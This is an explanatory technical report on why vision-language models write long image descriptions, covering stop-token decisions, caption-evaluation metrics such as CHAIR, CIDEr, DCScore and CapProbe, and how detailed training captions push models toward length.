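# Length Bias in Vision-Language Models: Why They List So Much of What Is in a Picture

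## What the behaviour is and how a model writes about a picture

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes images and text as input and writes text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use VLMs to read scanned forms, answer questions about charts and describe pictures, a use that matters most to blind and low-vision users. Given a photograph and no length limit, a VLM tends to write a paragraph or more that goes through the scene object by object, where a person might write one sentence. This tendency to write more than the request needs is one of three behaviours called length bias.

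### One photograph, four descriptions

Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, set four descriptions of the same photograph side by side. The photograph comes from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with captions by human annotators. One annotator described it in nine words: "There are three girls playing a video game together."

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the other three descriptions. For one, it was told to repeat the human caption at greater length without adding information. The result is 23 words long and describes the girls as "engaged in the activity of playing a video game together". For another, it was told to merge all five captions that annotators had written for the photograph. The result is 19 words long and describes the girls as young, sitting next to each other and playing on a Nintendo Wii with wheels.

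For the last description, the model received the photograph itself and a request to describe it, leave out emotional information and "Just describe what's there." In 76 words, the model places the girls on a white stool, describes their clothes from left to right (a red onesie, a pink top, a blue top), and mentions a game controller for each girl. It also describes the blue wall, the kind of room this probably is, and the lighting, which it calls "warm and soft".

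Word count is a poor guide to how much information each of these four texts contains. The 23-word paraphrase contains less than the 19-word composite. The words it adds to the human caption are padding, because they fit every picture the caption already fitted. Adding detail reduces the number of pictures a description fits, since far fewer photographs show three girls with a Wii and wheels than show three girls with a video game. Kapur and colleagues base their notion of specificity on this effect, defining it as how well a description picks out its image from a set of other images. People in their experiments preferred specific descriptions to padded ones of matched length.

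Detail can still be irrelevant. Mentioning the blue wall may well help to distinguish this photograph from thousands of others, but it is probably no use to someone who wants to know what the children are doing. Kapur and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for relevance, and they note that a description listing every visible object could be accurate, specific and unreadable.

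The 76-word paragraph also never states that the girls are playing a video game, which is the whole content of the human caption. Readers have to infer it from the controllers. The paragraph leaves out the Wii and the wheels too. It is more than three times as long as the next longest text, yet it lacks some of the information in the other three. This is only one example from an old model, but it is enough to show that length and completeness need to be measured separately.

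### How a picture becomes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. A VLM has to put the picture into the same form. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design. A vision encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A connector, often a small neural network, converts those lists into the format the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then receives these visual tokens together with the words of the request. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the language model takes in the converted patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings", and the researchers trained only the connector.

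The number of visual tokens a picture yields depends on its dimensions and the provider's settings. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives Claude's rule as one token for each block of 28 × 28 pixels, so a 1000 × 1000 pixel picture yields 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* divides a 1024 × 1024 pixel picture into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches and bills them as 1,229 tokens. For Gemini 4, Google's *Media resolution* page lists a default of about 1,120 tokens per image. Under Claude's rule, pictures of a bare wall and a crowded market yield the same number of tokens if they have the same dimensions. The tokens are not a list of the objects in the picture and do not determine how many objects the answer should name.

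The answer comes out one token at a time. At each step the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the visual tokens, the request and the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. With v for the visual tokens, x for the request and y₁ to yₙ for the answer, the probability of a whole answer is a product of these steps:

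P(y₁, …, yₙ | v, x) = P(y₁ | v, x) × P(y₂ | v, x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | v, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

That product has no separate term for length. A response's length depends on when the model produces the stop token, a special vocabulary entry also known as the end-of-sequence token or EOS. Once this token appears, the response is essentially complete (*Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) call the choice between the stop token and another word the "EOS decision". They note that the model makes this choice at every position in the text, though a well-trained model mostly produces the stop token right after a full stop.

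The paragraph about the three girls is an example. After the sentence about the game controllers, the model could have produced the stop token and ended the text at 48 words. It produced "The" instead and wrote a sentence about the background. At the next full stop it continued again and described the lighting.

If the stop token had the same chance q of coming up after every sentence, the average answer would be 1/q sentences long, or two sentences at q = 0.5 and five at q = 0.2. In real models, the chance changes with the picture and the text so far, but a modest shift in it can still turn a caption into a paragraph.

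An answer can also end because it reaches a maximum number of tokens set by the developer, which cuts the text off even in the middle of a sentence. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* page lists the code "end_turn" for an answer that finished naturally and "max_tokens" for one that hit the limit. Anyone who measures the length of descriptions has to separate the two, since the length of a cut-off answer is only a lower bound on how long it would have been.

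### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets all of these probabilities, including the stop token's. Developers usually start with an existing vision encoder and language model and join them using pairs of images and captions. The model predicts each token of the caption from the image and the preceding tokens, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the caption's actual next token more probable. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this process for a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first stage used about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material and adjusted only the connector. Later stages trained every part of the model on roughly two trillion more tokens. Captions can make up most of the early training, as in *Molmo2* (2026), where dense captioning (long captions that describe a scene in detail) accounted for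 60% of the first stage.

The model is then trained on instruction data, which are requests paired with good answers. It still predicts the next token, but it now learns to respond to a question or an order. The Qwen3-VL developers used about 1.2 million such examples, a third of them without any image.

In the last stage, preference or reward training, the model writes answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The Qwen3-VL developers included image captioning among the tasks for this stage. They rewarded answers that followed explicit constraints, including those on length, and for open-ended requests they rewarded agreement with human preferences. A bare request to describe a picture contains no constraint on length, so the reward for matching human preferences presumably is what mainly shapes the answer. Some developers skip this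 stage; Shapourian and colleagues left it for future work.

### Counting errors and omissions

Each additional sentence in a description can add true or false claims, so judging length requires counting both. A hallucination is a statement about an object, an attribute or a relation that the image does not support. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) divides hallucinations into similar categories. In the picture of the three girls, describing a dog on the floor when there is no dog would be an object hallucination. Saying the middle girl's top is green when it is not would be an attribute hallucination, and saying two of the girls are holding hands when they are not would be a relational one.

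The most common measure covers only objects. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. The software finds the object words in a caption and maps them onto the 80 object types that annotators marked in COCO photographs, so "player", for instance, counts as "person". It then checks each object against those annotations and against the human captions for the same photograph. Both checks are necessary because COCO marks dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and because people often leave visible objects out of their captions.

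CHAIR has two scores. CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and CHAIR-S is the share of descriptions that mention at least one such object. If a description names eight objects and one of them is absent from the image, its CHAIR-I is 1/8, or 12.5%. For CHAIR-S, it counts as one faulty description, as it would if all eight objects were absent.

Researchers often report object recall, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions, alongside the two CHAIR scores. If the annotators marked ten objects in the example and the seven correct mentions are all among them, recall is 70%. The reason for including recall, according to *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), is that a model can lower its hallucination scores by leaving out content. In the extreme case, the model names one obvious object and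 stops, which gives it zero on both CHAIR scores but a recall of only 10% in the example.

CHAIR-S rises as descriptions get longer, even when the model is no less accurate per object. If each mentioned object had an independent 5% chance of being absent from the picture, a description with three objects would contain at least one error 14% of the time, and one with twelve objects 46% of the time. A high CHAIR-S for long descriptions is therefore weak evidence that a model becomes less accurate as a description goes on.

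All three scores also cover only the 80 object types. They leave out the colours of the girls' clothes, the blue wall and the soft light, so most of that 76-word paragraph could be wrong without affecting CHAIR.

### Three meanings of "length bias"

In this report, length bias means a model's tendency to write long answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses the term for the tendency of models that grade other models' answers to favour the longer one, which is best called judge length bias to avoid confusion.

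In its third meaning, length bias is a tendency to pick the longer option in a multiple-choice test. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) showed models photographs of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and food, each with four written options. Accuracy was 2 to 38 percentage points lower than with equal-length options when the correct option was the short one, and 1 to 70 points higher when it was the long one. GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the effect too, in most cases less strongly than the smaller open models. The long options contained more visual detail than the short ones, so the test does not separate length from detail. Choosing between written options is also a different task from deciding when to end a description.

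### Everything, and unasked?

People often complain that VLMs describe everything in a picture, whether or not anyone asked them to. The example of the three girls already gives some reason to doubt that they describe everything. Whether they give detail unasked is harder to check than it looks, because many tests call for detail, and a model that answers those at length is following instructions. The CHAIR test in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail." and allows up to 512 tokens. One of the prompts in *How Much Can We Prune?* (2026) calls for "as much detail as the image supports".

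Kapur and colleagues' prompt, "Just describe what's there", comes closer to a neutral request, though it could be taken as an instruction to list everything. The sample request in Anthropic's guide, "Describe this image.", is about as bare as a request can be and leaves open how much detail the person wants. People tend to answer such requests briefly; Rohrbach and colleagues remark that captions are summaries and aren't generally expected to cover every object in the scene. Tests therefore need to check whether models really describe everything visible, and whether they do so when the request is this bare.

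## Measuring how long descriptions are and how much they cover

### Words, characters and tokens

Length is easier to measure than coverage. Researchers count it in words, characters or tokens. Word counts suit English but not Chinese or Japanese, which don't put spaces between words. Character counts avoid that problem, but they make a text with long words look longer than an equally informative one with short words. Token counts also roughly indicate a description's cost, since providers bill by the token.

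Token counts are comparable only if they come from the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers use different tokenizers. If one company's tokenizer cuts English into 20% more pieces than another's, the same description will seem 20% longer when counted with it. *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by counting every model's text with a single OpenAI tokenizer, o200k_base. English prose has very roughly four tokens for every three words, so 400 tokens are about 300 words. Formatting also adds tokens. In the paper's sample descriptions of one photograph, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus sorted the details under bold labels, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote plain paragraphs.

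Researchers measure a description's content by its coverage, which is how much of the image's checkable content it mentions, and its density, which is how much correct information it gives per unit of length. Both require someone to decide beforehand what a description could mention, and the measures differ mostly in how that decision is made.

### Why word-overlap scores fail on long text

The older approach compared a caption's wording with captions people had written for the same image. CIDEr is probably the best-known score of this kind. *CIDEr* (2014) splits all the captions into sequences of one to four words. It gives more weight to sequences that are frequent in the human captions for that image and less to those that are common across all images, so "video game" counts for more than "there are". The score is the average similarity between the weighted sequences in the model's caption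 and those in each human caption.

This works acceptably when both descriptions are short. *Benchmarking and Improving Detail Image Caption* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human captions in COCO average 10.6 words. A nine-word caption contains 30 sequences of one to four words. The 76-word paragraph about the three girls contains 298, so at least 268 of them have no match in the nine-word caption, whether or not they are true. Longer human descriptions do not solve the problem, because two people who each write 130 words about a scene will choose many different phrases.

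The version of CIDEr that the COCO evaluation server adopted, CIDEr-D, also multiplies the similarity by a length penalty. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) gives it as follows, where c is the length of the model's caption in words and r is the length of the human one:

penalty = exp(−(c − r)² / 2σ²), with σ = 6

A gap of six words multiplies the score by 0.61, and a gap of twelve by 0.14. For the 76-word paragraph and the nine-word caption, the gap is 67 words and the factor is about 10⁻²⁷, which is effectively zero. *CIDEr-R* (2021) points out that the penalty for a given gap is the same however long the human text is, so a twelve-word gap lowers the score by the same factor for a 136-word description as for a nine-word caption.

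In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) scored an older captioning model, BLIP-2, on three image collections whose human descriptions average 26, 45 and 136 words. BLIP-2 wrote 10 to 12 words per image, and its CIDEr score was 21.9 on the first collection, 1.7 on the second and 0.0 on the third. TinyLLaVA, a small model trained to give detailed descriptions, wrote about 71 words per image on the first collection and scored 3.6 there. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva attribute the drop in scores to the growing number of word sequences that can fail to match. If they used CIDEr-D, its length penalty alone would produce the score of 0.0.

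CIDEr also ranks models differently than people do. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected more than 6,000 human judgments comparing pairs of detailed descriptions, written by 14 models and by people. The correlation between CIDEr's ranking of the models and the human ranking was −0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. A rule that ignores the image and always picks the longer description reached 0.71.

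### Comparing details instead of wording

CAPTURE, the score that Dong and colleagues proposed as a replacement, compares the objects, attributes and relations in a model's description with those in a reference description. A parser extracts these items from both texts, and a filter drops 317 abstract nouns such as "foreground". The software then matches the two lists in three rounds, first pairing identical words, then pairing synonyms, and finally giving partial credit for phrases with similar meanings. For each of the three categories, it computes precision (the share of the model's items that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's items that match the description). It combines precision and recall into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high, and averages the three F1 scores with weights of 5 for objects, 5 for attributes and 2 for relations.

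CAPTURE scored TinyLLaVA well above BLIP-2, at 54.4 against 38.9, on the collection where CIDEr had scored it far below. But *SC-Captioner* (2025) notes that CAPTURE matches attributes without checking which objects they belong to. A description with a red shirt and a blue wall would get full marks for its colours against a reference with a blue shirt and a red wall. CAPTURE also measures precision against the reference text, so a true detail that the reference writer left out counts against the model. This is a serious drawback for judging long descriptions, which contain many such details. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, CAPTURE's model ranking correlated with the human one at 0.61, a lower correlation than that from simply picking the longer text.

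DCScore deals with the missing-detail problem by checking the image. Its inventors, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, split each text into the smallest statements that make sense on their own. A language model matches the statements in the model's description with those in a human reference, and GPT-4o looks at the image and judges each of the model's statements true or false. Precision is the share of the model's statements that are true. Recall is

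(matched + extra true) / (reference + extra true)

where "extra true" is the number of true statements with no match in the reference.

Suppose the reference contains 20 statements and the model makes 16, of which 14 are true. Ten of these are in the reference and four are not. Precision is 14/16, or 87.5%, and recall is (10 + 4) / (20 + 4), or 58%. Without credit for the four true statements missing from the reference, recall would be 50%. The F1 score is 70%. The final DCScore averages this with a second F1 score that covers only statements describing the image directly, leaving out remarks such as guesses about the mood.

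DCScore correlated with human ratings of 500 descriptions at 0.66, compared with 0.35 for CAPTURE and 0.05 for CIDEr. Dong and colleagues had found correlations of 0.47 for CAPTURE and 0.08 for CIDEr using their own human ratings. New metrics tend to do best in their inventors' tests, so CIDEr's poor results in both tests are more convincing than the exact size of either new metric's lead. Neither DCScore nor CAPTURE penalizes length. Under DCScore, every additional true statement raises both precision and recall, even if it is trivial or adds little specificity because it would fit thousands of other photographs.

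### Questions for a reader who cannot see the image

More recently, *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a description can stand in for its image. It uses 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images (everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots), which a language model answers from the description alone. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. Except on yes/no questions, the model can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption", which earns slightly more than the average for a random guess (0.30 points on a question with four options). An omission therefore lowers the score less than an error does, and an empty description would score about 30 out of 100 on four-option questions.

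CapProbe, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, works in a similar way but has more questions per image and gives separate figures for coverage and density. It contains 346 images from 37 subject areas. Segmentation software divided each image into an average of 5.4 regions, including background such as sky and walls. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded each region's position, type, colours, materials, visible text and other details. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then turned these records into questions with four options. The researchers removed near-duplicates and some of the questions on the subjects that had the most, and three annotators spent 200 hours checking the rest against the images. This left 25,650 questions, or 74 per image.

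Each VLM received the images with the request "Please describe this image in detail." The judge, a text-only model called Qwen3-32B, then answered the questions from the description alone. Besides the four options it had a fifth, "Not mentioned / Cannot be determined", which the researchers call "uncertain". With M for the number of questions, C for correct answers and U for uncertain ones, the main scores are:

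- Coverage = (M − U) / M
- Effective accuracy = C / (M − U)
- Overall accuracy = C / M = coverage × effective accuracy

Coverage here is the share of questions that the judge answered, whether correctly or not. Including the wrong answers matters little, because effective accuracy, the share of the judge's answers that were correct, was between 92.7% and 94.5% for all 13 models. The models differed mainly in how often their descriptions contained enough information for the judge to answer.

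For density, let image i have Mᵢ questions and Cᵢ correct answers, and let its description have Tᵢ tokens:

density of image i = 1000 × (Cᵢ / Mᵢ) / Tᵢ

Density is the fraction of an image's questions answered correctly per thousand tokens. Huang and colleagues report both mean density, which is the plain average across images, and global density, which is 1000 × ΣCᵢ / Σ(MᵢTᵢ) and gives more weight to images with long descriptions or many questions. GPT-4o ranks first on mean density, but GPT-5.5 ranks first on global density.

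### What the models wrote

The table lists ten of the 13 models that Huang and colleagues tested, from the shortest average description to the longest.

| Model | Tokens per image | Coverage | Overall accuracy | Global density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 173 | 36.4% | 34.4% | 1.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 50.5% | 47.5% | 2.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 303 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 1.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 348 | 56.9% | 53.0% | 1.51 |
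| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 58.3% | 54.4% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 409 | 59.4% | 55.1% | 1.33 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 409 | 66.3% | 61.9% | 1.47 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 433 | 67.7% | 63.1% | 1.43 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 553 | 65.7% | 61.1% | 1.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 561 | 73.7% | 68.7% | 1.19 |

Given the same request, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more than three times as much as GPT-4o and about two and a half times as much as GPT-5.5. Length therefore varies widely even among leading models released within a few months of each other. The newest models tested came out in June 2026, and the figures may not hold for later ones.

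### Does more text keep adding information?

GPT-5.5 reached 47.5% overall accuracy in 222 tokens. With 74 questions per image, that is about 35 correct answers, or 158 per thousand tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68.7% in 561 tokens, which is about 51 correct answers, or 91 per thousand tokens. Gemini's description is 339 tokens longer and supports about 16 more correct answers. If Gemini had simply added those tokens to GPT-5.5's text, they would yield 46 correct answers per thousand tokens, less than a third of GPT-5.5's rate.

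This looks like diminishing returns, as one would expect if models start with the main things in a picture and then move on to smaller ones. But Gemini and GPT-5.5 also differ in what they can make out in an image, which details they pick and how they format the answer, and any of these could affect accuracy. The table has several examples of how much the model matters. Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-VL-8B both average 409 tokens, yet their coverage differs by seven points. Qwen3.5-122B writes 144 more tokens than the larger Qwen3.5-397B but covers slightly less. Kimi K2.5 covers a little more than Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer tokens.

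A fairer test has the same model write at different lengths. Yang and colleagues did this with several prompts. Captions averaged 21 words when the prompt asked for "a very short caption", 317 words when it said "Describe this image in detail", and 471 words when it asked for a very long and comprehensive caption. (Their supplement gives somewhat different averages of 22, 356 and 510 words.) Going from the short captions to the detailed ones raised scores by 33.8 points on average, or about 11 points per hundred added words. Going from the detailed captions to the longest ones raised scores by only 0.35 points, or about 0.2 points per hundred added words.

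Part of this flattening could come from the questions. GPT-5 already scored 90.3 with the middle prompt, so it had little left to gain, and the longer text may have contained true details that no question covered. I would expect that to matter much less for weaker models, which had more room to improve, but they gained little too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 79.0 to 81.0, and LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, went from 66.0 to 68.8. A bigger weakness in the evidence is that there are no measurements between 21 and 317 words, so the gains could have levelled off at 80 words or at 250.

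Longer descriptions can even score lower. In another condition, Yang and colleagues gave the models a list of topics to cover, such as object presence and colour. The descriptions grew to 650 words on average, the longest of all, but scored lower than the very long captions in 23 of 25 question categories. The models often went through the list covering each topic briefly, and described the picture less well.

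### How much gets left out

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage in CapProbe, but the judge still couldn't answer 26% of the questions from its descriptions. For GPT-4o, the figure was 64%. So these models don't describe everything in a picture, even when asked for detail.

The exact size of the gap is less certain because it depends on the judge. When Huang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B with two smaller judges, Gemini's overall accuracy changed from 68.7% to 43.3% with one and to 78.2% with the other. The three VLMs they rechecked stayed in the same order, so comparisons between models seem more reliable than any single percentage. Gemini's first place should also be treated cautiously, because Gemini wrote the records behind the questions, and those records may favour the kinds of detail it tends to mention. However, GPT-5.5 also helped write the questions and came second to last.

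A description can also mention an object and still leave a question about it unanswered. One sample question is about the shape of the silver head on a microphone that a young man is holding. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5 all mention the microphone but not the shape of its head. Across the benchmark, models did worst on counts, camera angle and attributes, and relatively well on recognising what things are. The missing quarter therefore probably consists more of properties than of whole objects, and many of the missing details would interest few readers. However, the questions cover only about five regions per image, and Huang and colleagues did not check how many important objects the segmentation had missed. A crowded market stall could contain dozens of items that no question covers.

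Even long descriptions seem to omit some details that the model can see. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered close to 98% of their questions correctly when it had the image, but accuracy fell by about nine points when the text-only reader had to rely on GPT-5's description. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the drop was about 16 points. The reader's mistakes may account for part of these drops.

None of these tests shows how much detail people get without asking for it. CapProbe's prompt includes the words "in detail", and Cheng and colleagues used ten prompts for detailed descriptions. CaptionQA's prompts call for detail, a very short caption or a list of topics. People also write at length when the task is a detailed description. The human texts in the 136-word collection are about as long as GPT-4o's descriptions, at 173 tokens, though Gemini's are roughly three times as long, at 561 tokens.

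## How training captions and the stop token set the length

COCO's annotators wrote about ten words per photograph, while the VLMs in the CapProbe test wrote 173 to 561 tokens. The models were given a different request from the annotators, and they had also learned from different captions. Between 2015 and 2024, captions in well-known collections grew from single sentences to paragraphs of about 200 words, and developers began to specify what each paragraph had to mention.

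### What people leave out of captions

COCO's rules kept captions short. *Microsoft COCO Captions* lists the rules "Describe all the important parts of the scene" and "Do not describe unimportant details". *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) lists two more, which ruled out describing past or future events and anything a person in the picture might say.

People leave a lot out even without such rules. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) trace this tendency, known as reporting bias, to the principles of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice. Speakers tend to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone looking at six cats will probably write "a group of cats", because counting takes effort and few readers need the number. If a cat is to the left of a dog, most people will write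 "a cat and a dog", since mentioning the position would suggest that it matters. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, use phrases like "left of" or "on top of" to describe where something is.

Instructions can change this. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 COCO photographs under the instructions for COCO and for two later datasets, LLaVA and PixMo, whose instructions mention counts and positions. Captions had to be at least eight words long. In a separate test, people captioned 50 of the photographs under the COCO instructions but had to write at least 50 words for each.

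| Instructions | Minimum length | Captions with positions | Captions with counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 words | 8% | 23% |
| LLaVA | 8 words | 17% | 38% |
| PixMo | 8 words | 21% | 43% |
| COCO | 50 words | 20% | 50% |

Asking people for counts and positions roughly doubled how often they gave them, and so did asking for 50 words without mentioning either. The 50-word test is small, and a longer text has more chances to include any given phrase. Still, it suggests that people who have to fill space turn to counts and positions unprompted, so a length requirement may be enough to produce something like an inventory. None of the 50-word captions mentioned what was absent from the picture or what came before or after the moment shown, whereas about half of captions did when Kamath and colleagues explicitly asked for these things.

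### Descriptions by a model that could not see

In 2023, developers who wanted a VLM to answer requests had few examples of requests with good answers. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a text-only version of GPT-4 to produce 158,000 of them. Instead of each COCO photograph, they gave GPT-4 its five human-written captions and a list of the objects annotators had marked, with the coordinates of a box around each. GPT-4 then wrote conversations, reasoning problems and 23,000 detailed descriptions. They used these to train LLaVA, one of the first open VLMs that could hold a conversation.

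*Instructify* (2025) reproduces the prompt for the detailed descriptions. GPT-4 had to write as if it were looking at the image and include "object counts, position of the objects, relative position between the objects". Unlike COCO's annotators, GPT-4 was not told to leave out unimportant details.

In one published example, the photograph shows people packing a black SUV in an underground car park. One human caption is "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV." The object list has twelve boxes: three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars, one of which is the SUV. The detailed description is 169 words long and mentions all twelve objects. None of the five human captions mentions the bicycle, the backpacks or the other cars.

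Working from the list also introduced errors. The boxes for one backpack and one suitcase are almost identical, so annotators probably marked the same bag twice, and the description counts it as two bags. The description also places one of the other cars behind the SUV and "slightly to the left", though the boxes for all three other cars lie at or beyond the SUV's right edge. Kamath and colleagues checked samples of the training data for LLaVA-1.5, a later version of the model, and found many wrong counts and positions.

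LLaVA's answers resembled this text even when the question was narrower. Liu and colleagues showed it a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a vehicle in a city street and asked "What's happening in the scene?" The answer is 108 words long and mentions other cars, a traffic light and a fire hydrant. It continues, "Additionally, there are two other people in the vicinity", one close to the man "and another further away". The description of the car park has a similar sentence about two suitcases. This is a single answer from an early model, but it clearly lists objects that nobody had asked about.

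The requests in LLaVA's training data may have contributed. Liu and colleagues wrote 16 requests for long descriptions, all of which call for detail in some way, such as "Write an exhaustive depiction of the given image". They paired another 11 requests, which called for a brief description, with 595,000 short captions from the web. Neither list contains a bare request like "Describe this image." The brief requests appeared only in the first stage of training, which adjusted the connector and left the language model unchanged. When Liu and colleagues then trained the language model, all the description requests came from the detailed list. Training therefore did much more to encourage a paragraph than a sentence in response to a bare request.

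### Ninety seconds of speech

In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) wanted long captions that were not written by another VLM. In their experience, people who type captions focus on a few prominent things, take a long time to write a paragraph and may paste in a chatbot's answer. So they had annotators describe each picture aloud, at first for at least 60 seconds and later for at least 90. A text-only language model then turned the transcripts into captions. The resulting dataset, PixMo-Cap, covers 712,000 images with captions averaging 196 words.

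Annotators had to answer seven questions as they spoke, covering the first impression, "the objects and their counts", any text, the positions of the objects, subtle details, the background, and the style and colour. GPT-4o-mini's 76-word paragraph about the three girls describes many of the same things, including clothes, positions, the blue wall and the lighting. OpenAI has not published what it trained that model on, so the resemblance doesn't prove where the model learned to write this way, but it does show how well such a checklist fits the typical VLM description.

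The time limit probably influenced length as much as the questions did. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, 60 to 90 seconds gives 150 to 225 words, and the minimum was the same for a crowded street and a nearly empty picture. One caption in the collection, for a black and white sketch of a boat, describes the sails and the lettering, then ends with a sentence about how the detail "highlights the craftsmanship and artistry involved in this sketch". That sentence could come from the annotator filling time or from the language model polishing the transcript. Either way, a model trained on this caption learns to keep writing after it has described what is visible.

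PixMo-Cap also links long captions to bare requests. Deitke and colleagues wrote about 30 prompts to go with the captions. Some of these call for length, such as "Write a long caption", but others are simply "describe the image" and "describe this". A model trained on these pairs learns that a paragraph is the normal answer to a request that mentions no length at all. (In the first stage of training, most prompts also included a hint about the desired length.)

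Developers have good reasons to want such captions. Adding PixMo-Cap to the training data raised Molmo's average score from 74.9 to 76.9 on 11 benchmarks, most of which don't involve writing descriptions. For most of the project, Deitke and colleagues chose between designs by scoring the resulting captions for completeness and accuracy. Across 22 experiments, that score had a correlation of 0.82 with the benchmark average. A long caption gives the model more facts to connect with each picture, and the model's tendency to write at length may be largely a side effect.

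Other developers have used similar instructions. One prompt in *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), a collection of machine-written captions, reads "All objects, along with its count and positions must be described". *Caption First, VQA Second* (2026) instructs the captioning model to "describe all identifiable information as completely as possible" within the main content of the image, but excludes the menus and footers of web pages. But detailed captions don't have to be inventories. *ImageInWords* (2024) instructs human annotators to describe objects in order of prominence and lets them call three blurry figures in a café "people in the background".

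### What the stop decision depends on

A model continues its answer until it produces the stop token, so long training captions can affect the length of answers only by changing when the model produces that token. Yue and colleagues examined how this happens in the smaller, seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, whose training data included the 23,000 detailed descriptions.

They began by measuring which parts of the input influence the choice of the next token. A language model computes attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes at the current position. Yue and colleagues multiplied each weight by how strongly the training loss would react to a change in it:

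I = |A × ∂L/∂A|

Here A is an attention weight, L is the loss for the next token, and I is the influence of that connection. They computed this influence for 500 of the detailed descriptions and compared the stop token with ordinary words near the end of the last sentence. For ordinary words, the current sentence had about as much influence as all the earlier sentences together, although it is much shorter. For the stop token, the earlier sentences had most of the influence. Yue and colleagues concluded that whether the model stops depends on the whole text.

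That comparison has a weakness, because the stop token comes after a full stop, while the ordinary words came from the middle of a sentence. If the first word of a new sentence also depends mostly on earlier sentences, the result would apply to sentence boundaries in general. The first words of later sentences would have been a better control.

The next experiment is more convincing, because it changed what the model had to describe. Yue and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the same descriptions and read off the probability of the stop token after each sentence. The probability rose towards the end of the text, which could simply mean that the model had learned how long descriptions usually are. To rule that out, they kept the number of words constant and altered the input in three ways:

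- They covered the image with noise, so that less of it was recognizable. The stop probability went up.
- They placed a second, random image next to the original one, so that the text left part of the input undescribed. The stop probability went down.
- They hid the first 30 tokens of the description from the model. The stop probability went down.

Position alone can't explain these changes. They fit the idea that the model compares the text with the image and becomes more likely to stop as the text covers more of the image. If so, a busier picture should get a longer description.

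This evidence leaves some room for doubt. When Yue and colleagues replaced the image with an unrelated one, the stop probability also fell. They took this as further support, since the text no longer covered the image. But the text had also become false, which might itself have lowered the stop probability. The descriptions also came from LLaVA-1.5's own training data, so the model may have partly memorized where they ended.

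### Why a long caption makes stopping costly

If the model can tell when it has covered what it sees, it is puzzling that it continues past that point. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the way training treats the stop token. The standard loss at each position is

L = −log p(y)

where y is the token that comes next in the training caption. All probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of y means lowering that of other tokens, and the stop token is one of them.

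The third sentence of the car park description ends with the people packing their luggage for a trip, and a reader could reasonably consider the picture described at that point. If the model gives the stop token a probability of 0.3 there and gives 0.4 to "In", the next word in the caption, the loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92 with natural logarithms. Moving all of the stop token's probability to "In" would reduce the loss to −log 0.7, or 0.36. Training therefore makes the model less likely to stop there.

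The size of this push follows from the loss. A model computes a raw score z for every token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(z) for one token by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. The derivative of the loss with respect to the stop token's score is

- p(stop), where the caption continues
- p(stop) − 1, where the caption ends

Training moves the stop token's score in the opposite direction to the derivative. This lowers the score wherever the caption continues, most of all where the model gave stopping the highest probability, and raises it only at the end of the caption.

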